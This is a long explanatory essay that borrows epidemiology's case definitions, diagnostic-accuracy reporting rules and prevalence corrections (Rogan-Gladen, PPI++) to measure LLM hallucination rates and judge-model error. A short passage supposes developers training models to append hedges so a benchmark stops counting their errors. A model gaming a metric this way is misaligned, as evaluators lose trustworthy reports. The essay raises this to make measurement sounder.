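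Broad definitions are useful for early warning. If someone may have plague or anthrax, officials want to know before laboratory results arrive. But broad definitions also produce false alarms. CDC's definition of a suspected case of rubella was any generalised rash that came on suddenly, which also covers rashes from chickenpox and drug allergies. The EU's equivalent grade is a "possible" case, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/945* (2018) acknowledges that this grade will include some false positives.

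Researchers looking for the cause of an outbreak need a stricter definition. In an outbreak of one type of salmonella, including everyone with diarrhoea would add people who were ill for other reasons and make the source harder to find. If the register records the grade of each case, officials can act on suspected cases and researchers can later analyse only the confirmed ones.

Counting only confirmed cases can underestimate the total, because it excludes anyone who was ill but not tested. In a large outbreak, officials may decide that testing every patient would be wasteful and leave many cases classified as probable. Some diseases have no distinctive test. For Kawasaki syndrome, a childhood illness of unknown cause, a confirmed case requires a fever, at least four of five physical signs, and the absence of a more reasonable explanation.

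### The 1993 AIDS definition

On January 1, 1993, CDC broadened its definition of AIDS for adults and adolescents. Until then, a case usually meant someone with HIV who had developed an opportunistic illness, one that occurs more often or is more severe in people with weakened immune systems. The new definition added three illnesses, including tuberculosis of the lungs. It also counted anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells per microlitre of blood. HIV attacks these immune cells, and people usually fall below that level before their first opportunistic illness.

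In March 1994, CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* reported 103,500 AIDS cases for 1993, up 111% from 1992. Of these, 55,432 qualified only under the added criteria. Much of the rise was temporary, because health departments were also reporting people whose conditions were diagnosed before 1993. Reports fell from 33,875 in the first quarter to 18,957 in the fourth.

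Subtracting the new kinds of case leaves 48,068, a fall of 2% from 1992. But this isn't quite the number that the old definition would have produced. Once a department had reported someone because of a low CD4 count, it might not report an opportunistic illness that the same person had or later developed. Following up other reports might have revealed illnesses that would otherwise have gone unreported.

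CDC published a better comparison that November in *Trends in AIDS Diagnosis and Reporting Under the Expanded Surveillance Definition*. It used data from a separate project to estimate how long people with a given CD4 count take to develop an opportunistic illness. The median for those reported on CD4 count alone was 19 months. CDC then estimated when each of these people would have become a case under the old definition, added these estimates to the illnesses doctors had diagnosed, and adjusted both for late reports.

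| Method of counting | 1992 | 1993 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports, under each year's definition | 49,016 | 103,500 | +111% |
| Reports that met the old criteria | 49,016 | 48,068 | −2% |
| Estimated new opportunistic illnesses | 60,000 | 62,000 | +3% |

The estimate is imperfect because some people would die before developing an opportunistic illness, and others already had an unreported one. Preliminary corrections for both would have raised the 1992 figure by about 2% and the 1993 figure by about 3%, which would hardly have changed the trend.

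A single conversion factor would not have worked, because the effect of the added criteria varied by state and sex. They accounted for 35% of cases in North Carolina and 71% in Colorado, and reports rose by 151% among women but 105% among men. Hallucination definitions can also affect models unevenly, as they did in FaithBench.

### China's COVID-19 definitions

China's National Health Commission issued seven versions of its COVID-19 case definition between January 15 and March 3, 2020. *Effect of changing case definitions for COVID-19 on the epidemic curve* (Tsang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) estimated how much three of the changes increased the share of infections that health authorities counted as cases.

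| Version | Start date | Main rules or changes | Estimated increase in share detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 15 | Link to Wuhan, signs of viral pneumonia, failed antibiotic treatment, full genome sequencing | |
| 2 | January 18 | Antibiotic failure no longer required; PCR test accepted | 7.1 times |
| 4 | January 27 | Links to other affected areas accepted; fewer clinical signs required | 2.8 times |
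| 5 | February 4 | In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, chest imaging could replace a virus test | 4.2 times |

Version 3 changed only the classification of severe cases. Tsang and colleagues did not estimate the effects of versions 6 and 7 because their data ended on February 20.

When the share of infections detected rises during an epidemic, the epidemic appears to grow faster than it does. Suppose there are 100 new infections one week and 200 the next. If the case definition used in the first week catches 10% of infections and a broader one used in the second catches 40%, reported cases rise from 10 to 80, an eightfold increase, when infections have only doubled.

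To separate the two effects, Tsang and colleagues assumed that infections grew at a steady exponential rate until January 23, when the authorities locked down Wuhan, and changed at a different rate afterwards. They attributed additional increases around each new version of the case definition to the change in definition. They also allowed for people who fell ill up to 10 days before a change but were diagnosed under the new version. They could then estimate how many cases would have been counted if version 5 had applied from the start.

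The model estimates 232,000 cases by February 20, compared with the 55,508 that China had confirmed. The gap was widest at the beginning. China confirmed 114 cases in people who fell ill in Wuhan by January 1, about 1% of the model's estimate of 11,000. With the adjustment, cases in Wuhan doubled every 8.7 days before the lockdown, and without it they appeared to double every 4.5 days. Over 26 days, cases would increase eightfold at the slower rate and more than fiftyfold at the faster one.

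These estimates are much less certain than the AIDS figures. The 95% interval for the 232,000 is 161,000 to 359,000, and even that depends on the assumption of steady growth. Laboratories were expanding their testing during the same weeks, which would also have raised the share of cases detected, and this effect is hard to separate from that of the changing definitions. The estimates are also based on each change having the same effect throughout China, although the rule on chest imaging applied only in Hubei.

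Other researchers dealt with the changes in case definition more simply. According to *Control strategies against COVID-19 in China*, modelling papers usually used data only up to February 13, when the new Hubei rule caused a surge in reported cases. *Using Reports of Symptoms and Diagnoses on Social Media* adjusted for that surge but not for the other versions of the definition, because their release dates did not coincide with abrupt changes in the daily count.

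The estimates from Tsang and colleagues suggest that this was a mistake, since they found the largest effect for version 2. Cases were already multiplying then, and were reported an average of 8.6 days after symptoms began, so a broader definition could look like faster growth instead of a sudden jump. A smooth series is therefore weak evidence that a change of definition had no effect.

### The Brighton levels

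The Brighton Collaboration, an international network of vaccine safety experts, writes case definitions for health problems that may follow vaccination. Researchers in different countries can use these definitions to combine their data. Each definition has up to three levels of diagnostic certainty, with level 1 the most certain. A fourth category is for reports with too little evidence to decide, and a fifth is for events that are not cases.

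*Neonatal encephalopathy* defines a type of disturbed brain function in newborns and divides the definition into levels. At level 1, the baby has abnormal alertness or seizures, difficulty breathing, and poor muscle tone. At level 2, the baby has abnormal alertness or seizures and one of the other two signs. At level 3, the baby has only abnormal alertness or seizures. *Neonatal seizures* instructs the assessor to start with the lowest level, move up for as long as the evidence meets the next set of criteria, and record the highest level reached.

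The levels describe only the strength of the evidence. *Stillbirth* stresses that they do not measure the severity or cause of an event, and that assessors should always record severity separately. The definition of stillbirth has three levels even though every case is a death. Strength of evidence and severity may still be related in practice. For example, a newborn with all three signs of encephalopathy is probably sicker, on average, than one with abnormal alertness alone.

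Assessors can also assign a level without knowing the cause. In a study at a hospital in Addis Ababa, *Applicability of selected Brighton Collaboration case definitions in low-resource settings*, three physicians identified 203 cases of conditions from a vaccine-monitoring list. They graded every case, regardless of whether the patient had received a COVID-19 vaccine.

Hallucination studies could make the same distinctions. Suppose a chatbot gives a drug dose that nobody has been able to check, and also cites a paper with a year that a librarian has confirmed is wrong. The dose may be correct, but could do serious harm if it isn't. The wrong year is probably harmless. A single score that combined certainty with severity might make the two look equally important. Cause is also separate, because an assessor can establish that an answer is false without knowing whether the model invented it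 or learned it from an outdated page.

### What could carry over to hallucinations

The most useful practice to borrow from epidemiology is probably a written rule for what counts as a case. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) has a table of more than 180 entries showing how papers have used the term. One paper describes hallucination as fabricated information with untraceable references, and another as fabricated output that the model delivers with great certainty. These descriptions explain the idea, but a grader couldn't use them to decide whether to count a true statement that has a wrong citation, or a false one that the model hedges.

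Even a detailed definition can be hard to apply if it is written as ordinary prose. *The Logic of Surveillance Guidelines* makes this criticism of the Brighton definitions, which clinicians find hard to check against a patient's symptoms and programmers find hard to automate. For example, Level 2 of the encephalopathy definition joins its three criteria with "and" and then "or", without brackets. A doctor will understand it, but a program that evaluates "and" first would accept a baby whose only sign is poor muscle tone.

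US epidemiologists avoid this ambiguity by marking each criterion with a letter. *How to Read Sufficient/Necessary/One or More Notation*, from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists, defines S as a criterion sufficient by itself to report a case, N as a necessary criterion, and O as one of a group in which at least one must apply. A benchmark could publish its rules in this form and give the same rules to annotators and judge models. The content of the rules would still matter more than their layout, as it did when Valjakka and colleagues varied both.

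Reporting levels of certainty would help with cases that a grader cannot settle. For the TruthfulQA responses, a publisher could report clear hallucinations and unclear verdicts separately and let readers decide whether to add them together. If a program failed to look up a citation, that citation would go in the category for insufficient evidence, separate from citations the program searched for and did not find. FaithBench's "questionable" label does not serve this purpose, because it marks disagreements that more evidence would not always settle.

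Grades would also let evaluators combine cheap automatic checks with expensive human ones. A detector could flag suspected hallucinations in every output, and people could confirm or reject a sample of them. A company watching for sudden deterioration would look at the suspected cases, as health officials do with plague. But someone deciding whether to rely on a particular answer should still check that answer, for the same reason that a doctor does not diagnose Lyme disease from the surveillance definition.

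Version numbers take almost no effort to add. Tsang and colleagues could estimate the effect of each Chinese case definition because they knew when it took effect and what had changed. AI publishers sometimes provide this information, as Artificial Analysis does by labelling its current test v1.1. It is harder to find for Vectara's leaderboard, whose detector may have changed along with its articles in late 2025.

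When a definition changes, the publisher should count the same outputs under both versions. This would be much easier for AI than it was for AIDS. CDC had to estimate when patients would develop an illness, whereas anyone who has kept a model's answers can grade them again. The AIDS figures suggest that graders should apply both definitions in full, because a grader who stops as soon as an output meets the new definition will not produce a reliable count under the old one.

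### Where the analogy weakens

A disease rate normally has a population as its denominator. CDC, for example, divides a state's cases by its population. A benchmark's denominator is a set of prompts that somebody chose, often for their difficulty. In the orthodontic study by Allaf and Ozcan, the rate of clinical errors depended on how many questions contained something made up. Even a perfect case definition would not make such a rate apply to ordinary users. The comparison with disease works better for a sample of real conversations, such as the one from ChatEHR.

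A shared case definition makes counts more comparable, but they can still be incomplete. In 2022, 62,551 cases of Lyme disease were reported in the United States, while an estimated 476,000 are diagnosed there each year.

Counting cases is also harder with AI. For Lyme disease, the CDC counts a person at most once in a calendar year. One chatbot response can contain dozens of false claims, and it's not always obvious where one ends and the next begins. "The tower opened in 1899 in Lyon" could be one error or two. Models also repeat their errors later in a conversation, as they did in HalluHard. A definition of hallucination therefore needs rules for dividing text into claims and for counting repetitions. Graders who use different rules will report different rates even if they agree about what is false.

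The most basic difference is that a definition of hallucination has no underlying disease to detect. When China broadened its COVID-19 definition, doctors found more people with the same virus. Those infections existed whether or not anyone counted them, so Tsang and colleagues could try to estimate how many the earlier definitions had missed. When a benchmark starts to count true additions that the source does not support, it adds a different kind of output rather than more of what the old rule was meant to count, and no test can show which definition is right.

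Hallucinations are not a matter of opinion, because once a definition is fixed, a grader can miss cases, and better checking will find some of them. If the definition covers false dates, a reference book can settle whether a date is false. Hallucination resembles Kawasaki syndrome more than COVID-19, because the cases are whatever meets the written criteria. Doctors may one day find the cause of Kawasaki syndrome and revise its criteria to match, but a similar discovery is unlikely to settle whether "in Paris" is a hallucination when the reference contains only "1889".

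AI developers can train models to do well on a benchmark, whereas viruses do not adapt to the way health departments count them. If hedged errors did not count, a developer could lower a model's measured hallucination rate by teaching it to add "I may be mistaken" to every answer. A case definition for AI may therefore need revision when developers exploit it, even if nobody has learned anything new about hallucination.

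Researchers already use some of these practices separately. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* requires users to state their assumptions beforehand, Allaf and Ozcan grade errors by severity, and Artificial Analysis numbers its versions. None of these projects combines written criteria, levels of certainty and numbered revisions in one definition for other groups to adopt. Such a definition may exist under another name, but it is not in common use. Asgari and colleagues' distinction between major and minor errors is closer to a shared standard, since a hospital in Japan has adopted it, but it grades severity and not certainty.

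## Diagnostic tests: checking, correcting and reporting a grader

Even with a precise case definition, any grader applying it to thousands of outputs will make mistakes. Blood tests and scans make mistakes too, so medical researchers try a test on people whose condition they have established by a better method, then publish its sensitivity and specificity. Researchers can test a judge model for hallucination the same way, by running it on a set of outputs and using careful human labels as the reference standard.

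Medical researchers have also written rules for reporting such evaluations, and they have a formula for correcting a rate measured with an imperfect test.

### Rules for studies of tests

The best-known rules are STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy. In *STARD 2015*, Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) list 30 items that every report on a test's accuracy should include. They stress that a test's sensitivity and specificity can change with the kind of patient, the tests a patient has already had, and the reference standard. A reader therefore needs to know how the researchers obtained the figures before applying them elsewhere.

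Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extended the list to tests that use AI, in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. STARD-AI is for AI that diagnoses patients, so a study of a judge model is strictly outside its scope, as it is outside STARD's. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, rated STARD-AI highly overall, but warned that the added items make it long enough to discourage people from using it and that it will need regular updates.

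Reviewers of such studies use QUADAS to judge how biased the results may be. In the current version, QUADAS-3, they first describe an ideal trial of the test and then assess the published figures. The University of Bristol lists four areas to check for bias: the participants, the test under evaluation, the target condition and the analysis. Reviewers now rate each estimate separately instead of the whole study, a change introduced in *Quadas-3* (2026). This would suit HalluHard, where two students checked the judge on research answers. A reviewer could accept the judge's accuracy for that subject but object to applying that figure to law and medicine.

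The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, list 15 items to report in studies of how consistently people rate the same things. In *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)*, Gerke, Möller and colleagues (2018) distinguish agreement, the degree to which ratings are identical, from reliability, how well the ratings distinguish the rated objects from one another. The two raters who agreed on 90 of 100 responses but had a kappa of only 0.23 had high agreement and low reliability.

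### Faults that the rules would expose

Under STARD, authors must report how they selected participants and whether these were a random sample, a consecutive series or the people who were easiest to reach. How test cases are selected matters for graders too, since FaithBench's hard cases made HHEM look less accurate than it probably is.

The choice of test cases can also make a grader look too good. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* warns against choosing only high-quality cases. Llama-3-8B's perfect result on six simple cases, for example, poorly predicted its performance on real answers.

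Authors also have to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, annotators first compared each answer with the reference answer. If that did not settle a specific claim, they could search the web, and they could use AI tools for support but not as the only basis for a label. Nobody recorded how often they looked beyond the reference answer, so readers cannot tell how many labels depend on an annotator's own research, which another annotator might have done differently.

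Blinding means that the people who set the reference standard don't know the test's result. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested a judge that decides whether a title recommended by a language model is in a catalogue. People labelled the titles on a form that showed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the labels towards the verdict. The judge's measured error rates are therefore probably too low. A review of dental AI, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, treats this fault alone as enough to put the reference standard at high risk of bias.

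Choosing a cut-off after seeing the results also makes a grader look more accurate than it is. When Valjakka and colleagues used the ROUGE-L cut-offs that best suited their 900 answers, the method made 245 errors on the same answers. When they chose each cut-off on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the remaining third, the method made 258 errors. They reported both results and described the first as optimistic, as STARD requires. The difference is small because they were adjusting only one number for each model. A judge's prompt can be adjusted in many more ways, so a publisher who tries twenty prompts and keeps the best should test it on new answers.

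Indeterminate results can affect a grader's measured accuracy as well as the hallucination rate. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy of 84.0% leaves out summaries with the ambiguous labels "questionable" and "benign". If questionable summaries count as hallucinations and benign ones as sound, its balanced accuracy falls to about 78% with the same verdicts.

STARD requires authors to report how they treated such cases but does not prescribe a method. Banister, Ramsay and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulties with defining diagnostic accuracy study outcomes*, found little guidance on choosing one, even in medicine. In their glaucoma study, an eye scan could be normal, borderline, abnormal, indeterminate or missing, and they had to analyse several ways of turning these results into a diagnosis.

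A STARD flow diagram shows how many participants remain at each step from recruitment to the final analysis. The percentages in the forensic study by Fu and colleagues do not fit the number of deaths it covered, and a diagram would show whether some cases dropped out or the percentages are wrong.

STARD also calls for the full table of test results against the reference standard, with confidence intervals for the accuracy figures. The 87.9% agreement for HalluHard's judge on whether sources support claims does not show whether the judge was too strict or too lenient. With a little over 120 claims, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, and the true margin is larger because the claims come from only ten answers.

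Gerke and colleagues describe a medical student with the same problem on a larger scale. The student had ratings of 2,625 spots on arteries, but the spots came from only five vessels in three patients. The student asked for statistical help only after collecting all the data, and the planned analysis of agreement apparently never appeared.

Two GRRAS items would be useful for reporting human annotation. Researchers should state whether raters worked independently, according to the list reprinted in *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*. FaithBench's annotators worked independently only in the first round. Researchers should also state which population the raters represent, because specialists like FaithBench's might draw the line between benign and unwanted additions differently from ordinary readers.

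Publishing such rules does not ensure that people follow them. Bossuyt and colleagues cite evidence that studies reported only 1.4 more items on average after the first STARD list appeared in 2003. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 emergency ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. Hallucination researchers could expect similarly modest gains from a checklist unless journals and conferences enforced it.

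### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Researchers can also use a grader's error rates to correct the hallucination rate it measures. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of positive results is a poor estimate of how common a disease is, and explained how to adjust it.

Let T be the true hallucination rate, R the rate the grader reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader's flags come from two sources. It flags a share Se of the true hallucinations, and it wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of the sound outputs. So:

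R = Se × T + (1 − Sp) × (1 − T)

Collecting the terms that contain T gives:

R = T × (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for T gives the correction:

T = (R + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The invented judge model from the first section had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and flagged 24% of the answers. The formula gives (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, which is the true rate in that example.

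Whether an uncorrected rate is too high or too low depends on the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point at which false alarms and misses cancel out. Expressed as a hallucination rate, it is (1 − Sp) / (2 − Se − Sp), or 33% for the invented judge. Below that point, false alarms outnumber misses, so the uncorrected rate is too high; above it, the rate is too low. If one model hallucinates in 10% of its answers and another in 50%, their uncorrected rates will be 17% and 45%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 points to 28.

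*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. Its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to about 2% and one of 8% to about 6%, but hardly changes a rate of 20%. So a judge with few false alarms can still more than double a low rate. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures, and its main conclusions are the same with either.

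### How uncertain a corrected rate is

A corrected rate contains three kinds of sampling error. The judge graded only a sample of outputs, and people estimated its sensitivity and specificity from two further samples. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of corrected accuracy, and the equivalent for a hallucination rate is:

Variance of T = [R(1 − R)/n + T² × Se(1 − Se)/h + (1 − T)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/s] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

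Here n is the number of outputs the judge graded. To check the judge, people labelled h outputs as hallucinations and s as sound.

Suppose the invented judge, whose error rates come from 40 hallucinations and 160 sound answers, grades another 10,000 answers and flags 24% of them. That raw rate has a margin of error of only 0.8 percentage points, but it is biased. The corrected rate, 20%, has a margin of 6.5 points, and grading a million more answers would hardly reduce it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because errors on sound answers matter more when most answers are sound.

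Lee and colleagues therefore recommend checking a small pilot sample, for example ten outputs of each kind, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of. This is more efficient than labelling equal numbers of both. But it requires finding outputs of each kind, and hallucinations may be hard to find when they are rare.

Low rates are hard to measure in any case. If the true rate were 2% and the judge had the same error rates, it would flag 11.4% of the outputs, and most of those flags would be false alarms. Correction would bring the estimate back to 2% on average, but uncertainty about specificity alone would still leave a margin of about 6.5 points in either direction. Evaluators using this judge could not distinguish a model that never hallucinates from one that hallucinates in 5% of its answers.

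### Graders near chance

The denominator of the correction, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that does no better than chance. If a grader flags 30% of outputs at random, it flags 30% of the hallucinations and 30% of the sound outputs, so its sensitivity is 0.3 and its specificity is 0.7. It reports a rate of 30% whatever the true rate is. The correction then divides zero by zero, because the grader's verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

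A judge only slightly better than chance is almost as unhelpful as one at chance. With J at 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the judge to flag true cases more often than false ones, but in practice the margin has to be wide.

The formula can also produce impossible results. If a judge flags a smaller share of outputs than its false-alarm rate, the corrected rate is negative. According to Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, a rate below zero or above one is inconsistent with the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, three of four corrected rates for the film collection MovieLens were below zero, and one of the judge's error rates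 depended on only three labelled titles. Rounding the negative rates up to zero would have hidden the lack of labels. The corrected rates for Amazon products, 44.4% to 65.4%, were at least plausible.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a more complete failure. In one batch of conversations with AI agents that handle transactions, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula can give only zero or a negative number. In other batches, the judge flagged some defects, and the paper estimates that the true rate was three to six times the reported one. But it treats this as a rough illustration, because the formula needs sensitivity and rate to use the same unit, and the judge's sensitivity of about 20% was calculated over types of defect, while the rate was calculated over turns of conversation.

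### Using one model's error rates for another

Labelling outputs by hand is expensive, so a leaderboard's publisher may want to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that this works, even when some models hallucinate more than others, if the judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct.

This assumption can be tested with the data from Valjakka and colleagues, because one person labelled 300 answers from each of three models. The table uses GPT-5.4's verdicts with the factual-correctness prompt. Its last row corrects all three rates with the error rates measured on Llama's answers.

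| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations by human label | 134 (44.7%) | 114 (38.0%) | 153 (51.0%) |
| GPT-5.4's false alarms | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4's misses | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| Sensitivity | 0.903 | 0.851 | 0.889 |
| Specificity | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.728 |
| Rate reported by GPT-5.4 | 47.0% | 37.7% | 58.7% |
| Rate corrected with Llama's error rates | 44.7% | 32.7% | 59.6% |

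On Llama's answers, GPT-5.4 found 121 of 134 hallucinations and passed 146 of 166 sound answers. The correction returns exactly the human rate, but this is not evidence that it works, because the error rates come from the same answers as the rate being corrected.

For Mistral, the corrected rate is (0.587 + 0.880 − 1) / (0.903 + 0.880 − 1), or 59.6%. The judge's raw rate was already 7.7 points above the human figure of 51.0%, so the correction increases the error. It removes too few false alarms because it uses the 12% false-alarm rate from Llama's sound answers, while GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 27% of Mistral's. This may be because Mistral's answers were longer, since judges agreed less with the annotator on long answers.

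The correction also makes Gemma's rate less accurate. The raw figure was within half a point of the human one, but the corrected figure is more than 5 points too low. Gemma's lead over Mistral is 13 points by the human labels, 21 by the raw verdicts and almost 27 after correction.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result for Mistral. The corrected 59.6% has a 95% interval of about 51% to 68%, and the human figure is right at the edge of it. But the grader's specificity differs between Llama's answers and Mistral's by more than three standard errors, assuming the answers are independent. A publisher therefore has to measure a grader's error rates on each model's own outputs. If specificity is around 0.88, estimating it to within 5 points takes about 160 labelled sound answers per model.

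*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting with shared error rates can rank two models in the wrong order. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 12.7 points behind. The correction widened that apparent gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to chance on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, but had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's.

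Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, was too wide to be useful. On mathematics questions, the judges' J values for the two models were not clearly different and the models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points. Checking that error rates are similar is therefore not enough when two models are close in accuracy.

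### Combining human and automatic labels

If a publisher has to label some of every model's outputs anyway, prediction-powered inference usually makes better use of the labels. It combines a small sample labelled by people with a much larger set labelled by the judge:

Estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ sets how much the judge's verdicts affect the estimate. If λ is 0, the estimate is the rate from the human labels. The version called PPI++ sets λ to the value that gives the least uncertainty.

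Suppose people find hallucinations in 20% of the sample, while the judge flags 24% of the sample and 27% of the large set. The judge's figures suggest that hallucinations are slightly less common in the sample than in the large set. With a λ of 0.61, we add 0.61 times the 3-point difference to the human figure, which raises the estimate from 20% to 21.8%.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. A judge that flags too many outputs does so in both sets, and the subtraction removes the excess. This only works if the labelled sample represents the large set, so people should label a random selection of the same model's outputs.

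The table below uses the invented judge to show how much there is to gain. People have labelled a random sample of 200 answers, and the judge has graded 10,000 more from the same model and flagged 24% of those.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 24% | 0.8 points |
| Human labels alone | 20% | 5.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 20% | 6.5 points |
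| PPI++ | 20% | 4.2 points |

Here the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge. PPI++ makes the 200 human labels about as informative as 350 would be alone, which is a useful gain but much smaller than one might expect from 10,000 automatic labels. A better judge would increase the gain. With a judge near chance, λ falls towards zero and PPI++ relies on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction becomes very unstable.

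Researchers have applied prediction-powered inference (PPI) to models used as judges since at least *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024). *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used it to rank models on GPQA with human-verified labels for 5% of the data, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the true one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares PPI with the Rogan-Gladen correction, and according to Fiedler its simulations favour PPI++, especially when the judge is poor.

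PPI++ was also the best method in Fiedler's biology test, but it was not reliable. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and three of its four intervals missed the true difference. An unbiased method is right on average over many possible samples, but its estimate from a single sample can still be far off.

Judges may also agree with people too rarely to help much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences between chatbot answers in 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons. The paper proposes training a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, and using the judge's labels mainly there.

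Most of this work estimates accuracy or preferences. The formulas apply equally to hallucination rates, but researchers have rarely corrected these rates, as they did in the study of recommendations.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed procedure. But annotators overlook errors, and OpenAI concluded that its judge had caught some that people missed.

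Mistakes in the reference standard make a grader look worse than it is. Imagine 1,000 answers with 200 hallucinations, a perfect judge, and annotators who mislabel 5% of the hallucinations and 5% of the sound answers. The annotators label 230 answers as hallucinations, of which 190 are real and 40 are sound. The judge flags only 190 of those 230, so its measured sensitivity is 83%. Its measured specificity is 98.7%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with these figures changes the judge's rate from 20%, which is correct, to 23%, the rate the annotators would have reported. The correction adjusts the judge's rate to match the annotators' labels, whether or not those labels are right.

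One way to allow for this is to apply the same formula to the human rate. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, the two annotators disagreed on 9.7% of the answers they both labelled, close to the 9.5% expected if each independently mislabelled 5% of answers. If the main annotator had a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the corrected rate for Mistral would be 51.1%, almost the same as the 51.0% reported. The corrected rate would be about 54% if sensitivity were 90% instead, or about 48% if only specificity were 90%.

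Annotator error is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between 51.0% and the 59.6% obtained with Llama's error rates. For the higher figure to be right, the annotator would have had to miss one hallucination in seven without raising any false alarms. Annotator errors matter much more when hallucinations are rare, though. If a human annotator with 95% sensitivity and specificity finds a rate of 7%, the true rate is about 2%.

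A publisher can also improve the standard by having a second person check the labels. This person should check the outputs on which the judge and the annotator disagree, and a random sample of those on which they agree. Checking only the disagreements misses any mistake that both made, which tends to make the judge look too good.

Statistical models can sometimes estimate graders' error rates without a definitive standard, using only the pattern of their answers. *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) reviews these methods. Three graders who each answer yes or no can produce eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the true rate. The Dawid-Skene model, which one annotation project used to combine its labels,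 is based on a similar idea.

In its simplest form, this calculation is valid only if the graders make their mistakes independently. Judge models learn from much of the same text, so they may all mark the same popular myth as correct, and the calculation would then count it as true. The calculation also doesn't show which definition of hallucination the graders used. If all three flag every detail missing from the reference answer, it will estimate the rate of unfaithful answers, even if the publisher wanted the rate of false ones. *LLMs Judging LLMs* proposes a Bayesian method for cases without verified labels. Researchers state their assumptions about the judges as probabilities and obtain a range of results.

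Some labels, such as the designers' ratings of generated posters, have no correct answer to be checked against. If researchers treated one designer's labels as the reference standard, they could calculate a judge model's sensitivity and specificity, but both would depend on which designer they chose. They can instead follow GRRAS and report how well the judge agrees with each designer and how well the designers agree with one another.

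## A protocol for comparable rates

Several groups have proposed common practices for measuring hallucination or for testing language models in general. Each proposal covers only part of what a reader needs to compare two rates.

### Existing proposals

Norman and colleagues want hallucination benchmarks to be repeatable, open and written with experts. Developers can run a repeatable test themselves while they build a model, instead of sending one version after another to a public leaderboard. In a 2015 image-recognition contest, one team submitted 200 models, more than all the other entrants combined. Openness means publishing the questions, the code and the scores.

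Their case for involving experts from the start comes partly from their own failed attempt. They collected answers to 64 questions about voting rules and medical complaints from GPT-3.5 Turbo and two experts, then scored all the answers with automatic hallucination metrics. The physician's answers scored considerably worse than the model's, mainly because they contained more factual claims. He also cited no sources, and when pressed for one he replied "med school". With one expert per subject, this is only an anecdote, but it shows how an unvalidated metric can penalise expertise. The proposal does not settle which denominator to use or how to handle the grader's errors, and published questions can end up in a model's training data.

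*The Scoring Problem in Multi-Model LLM Benchmarks* proposes that publishers score every test in three ways, use two judge models, and have people settle unclear cases. Readers would then see the whole range of possible rates instead of a single figure. However, both judges may confidently pass the same false answer, in which case no person would review it.

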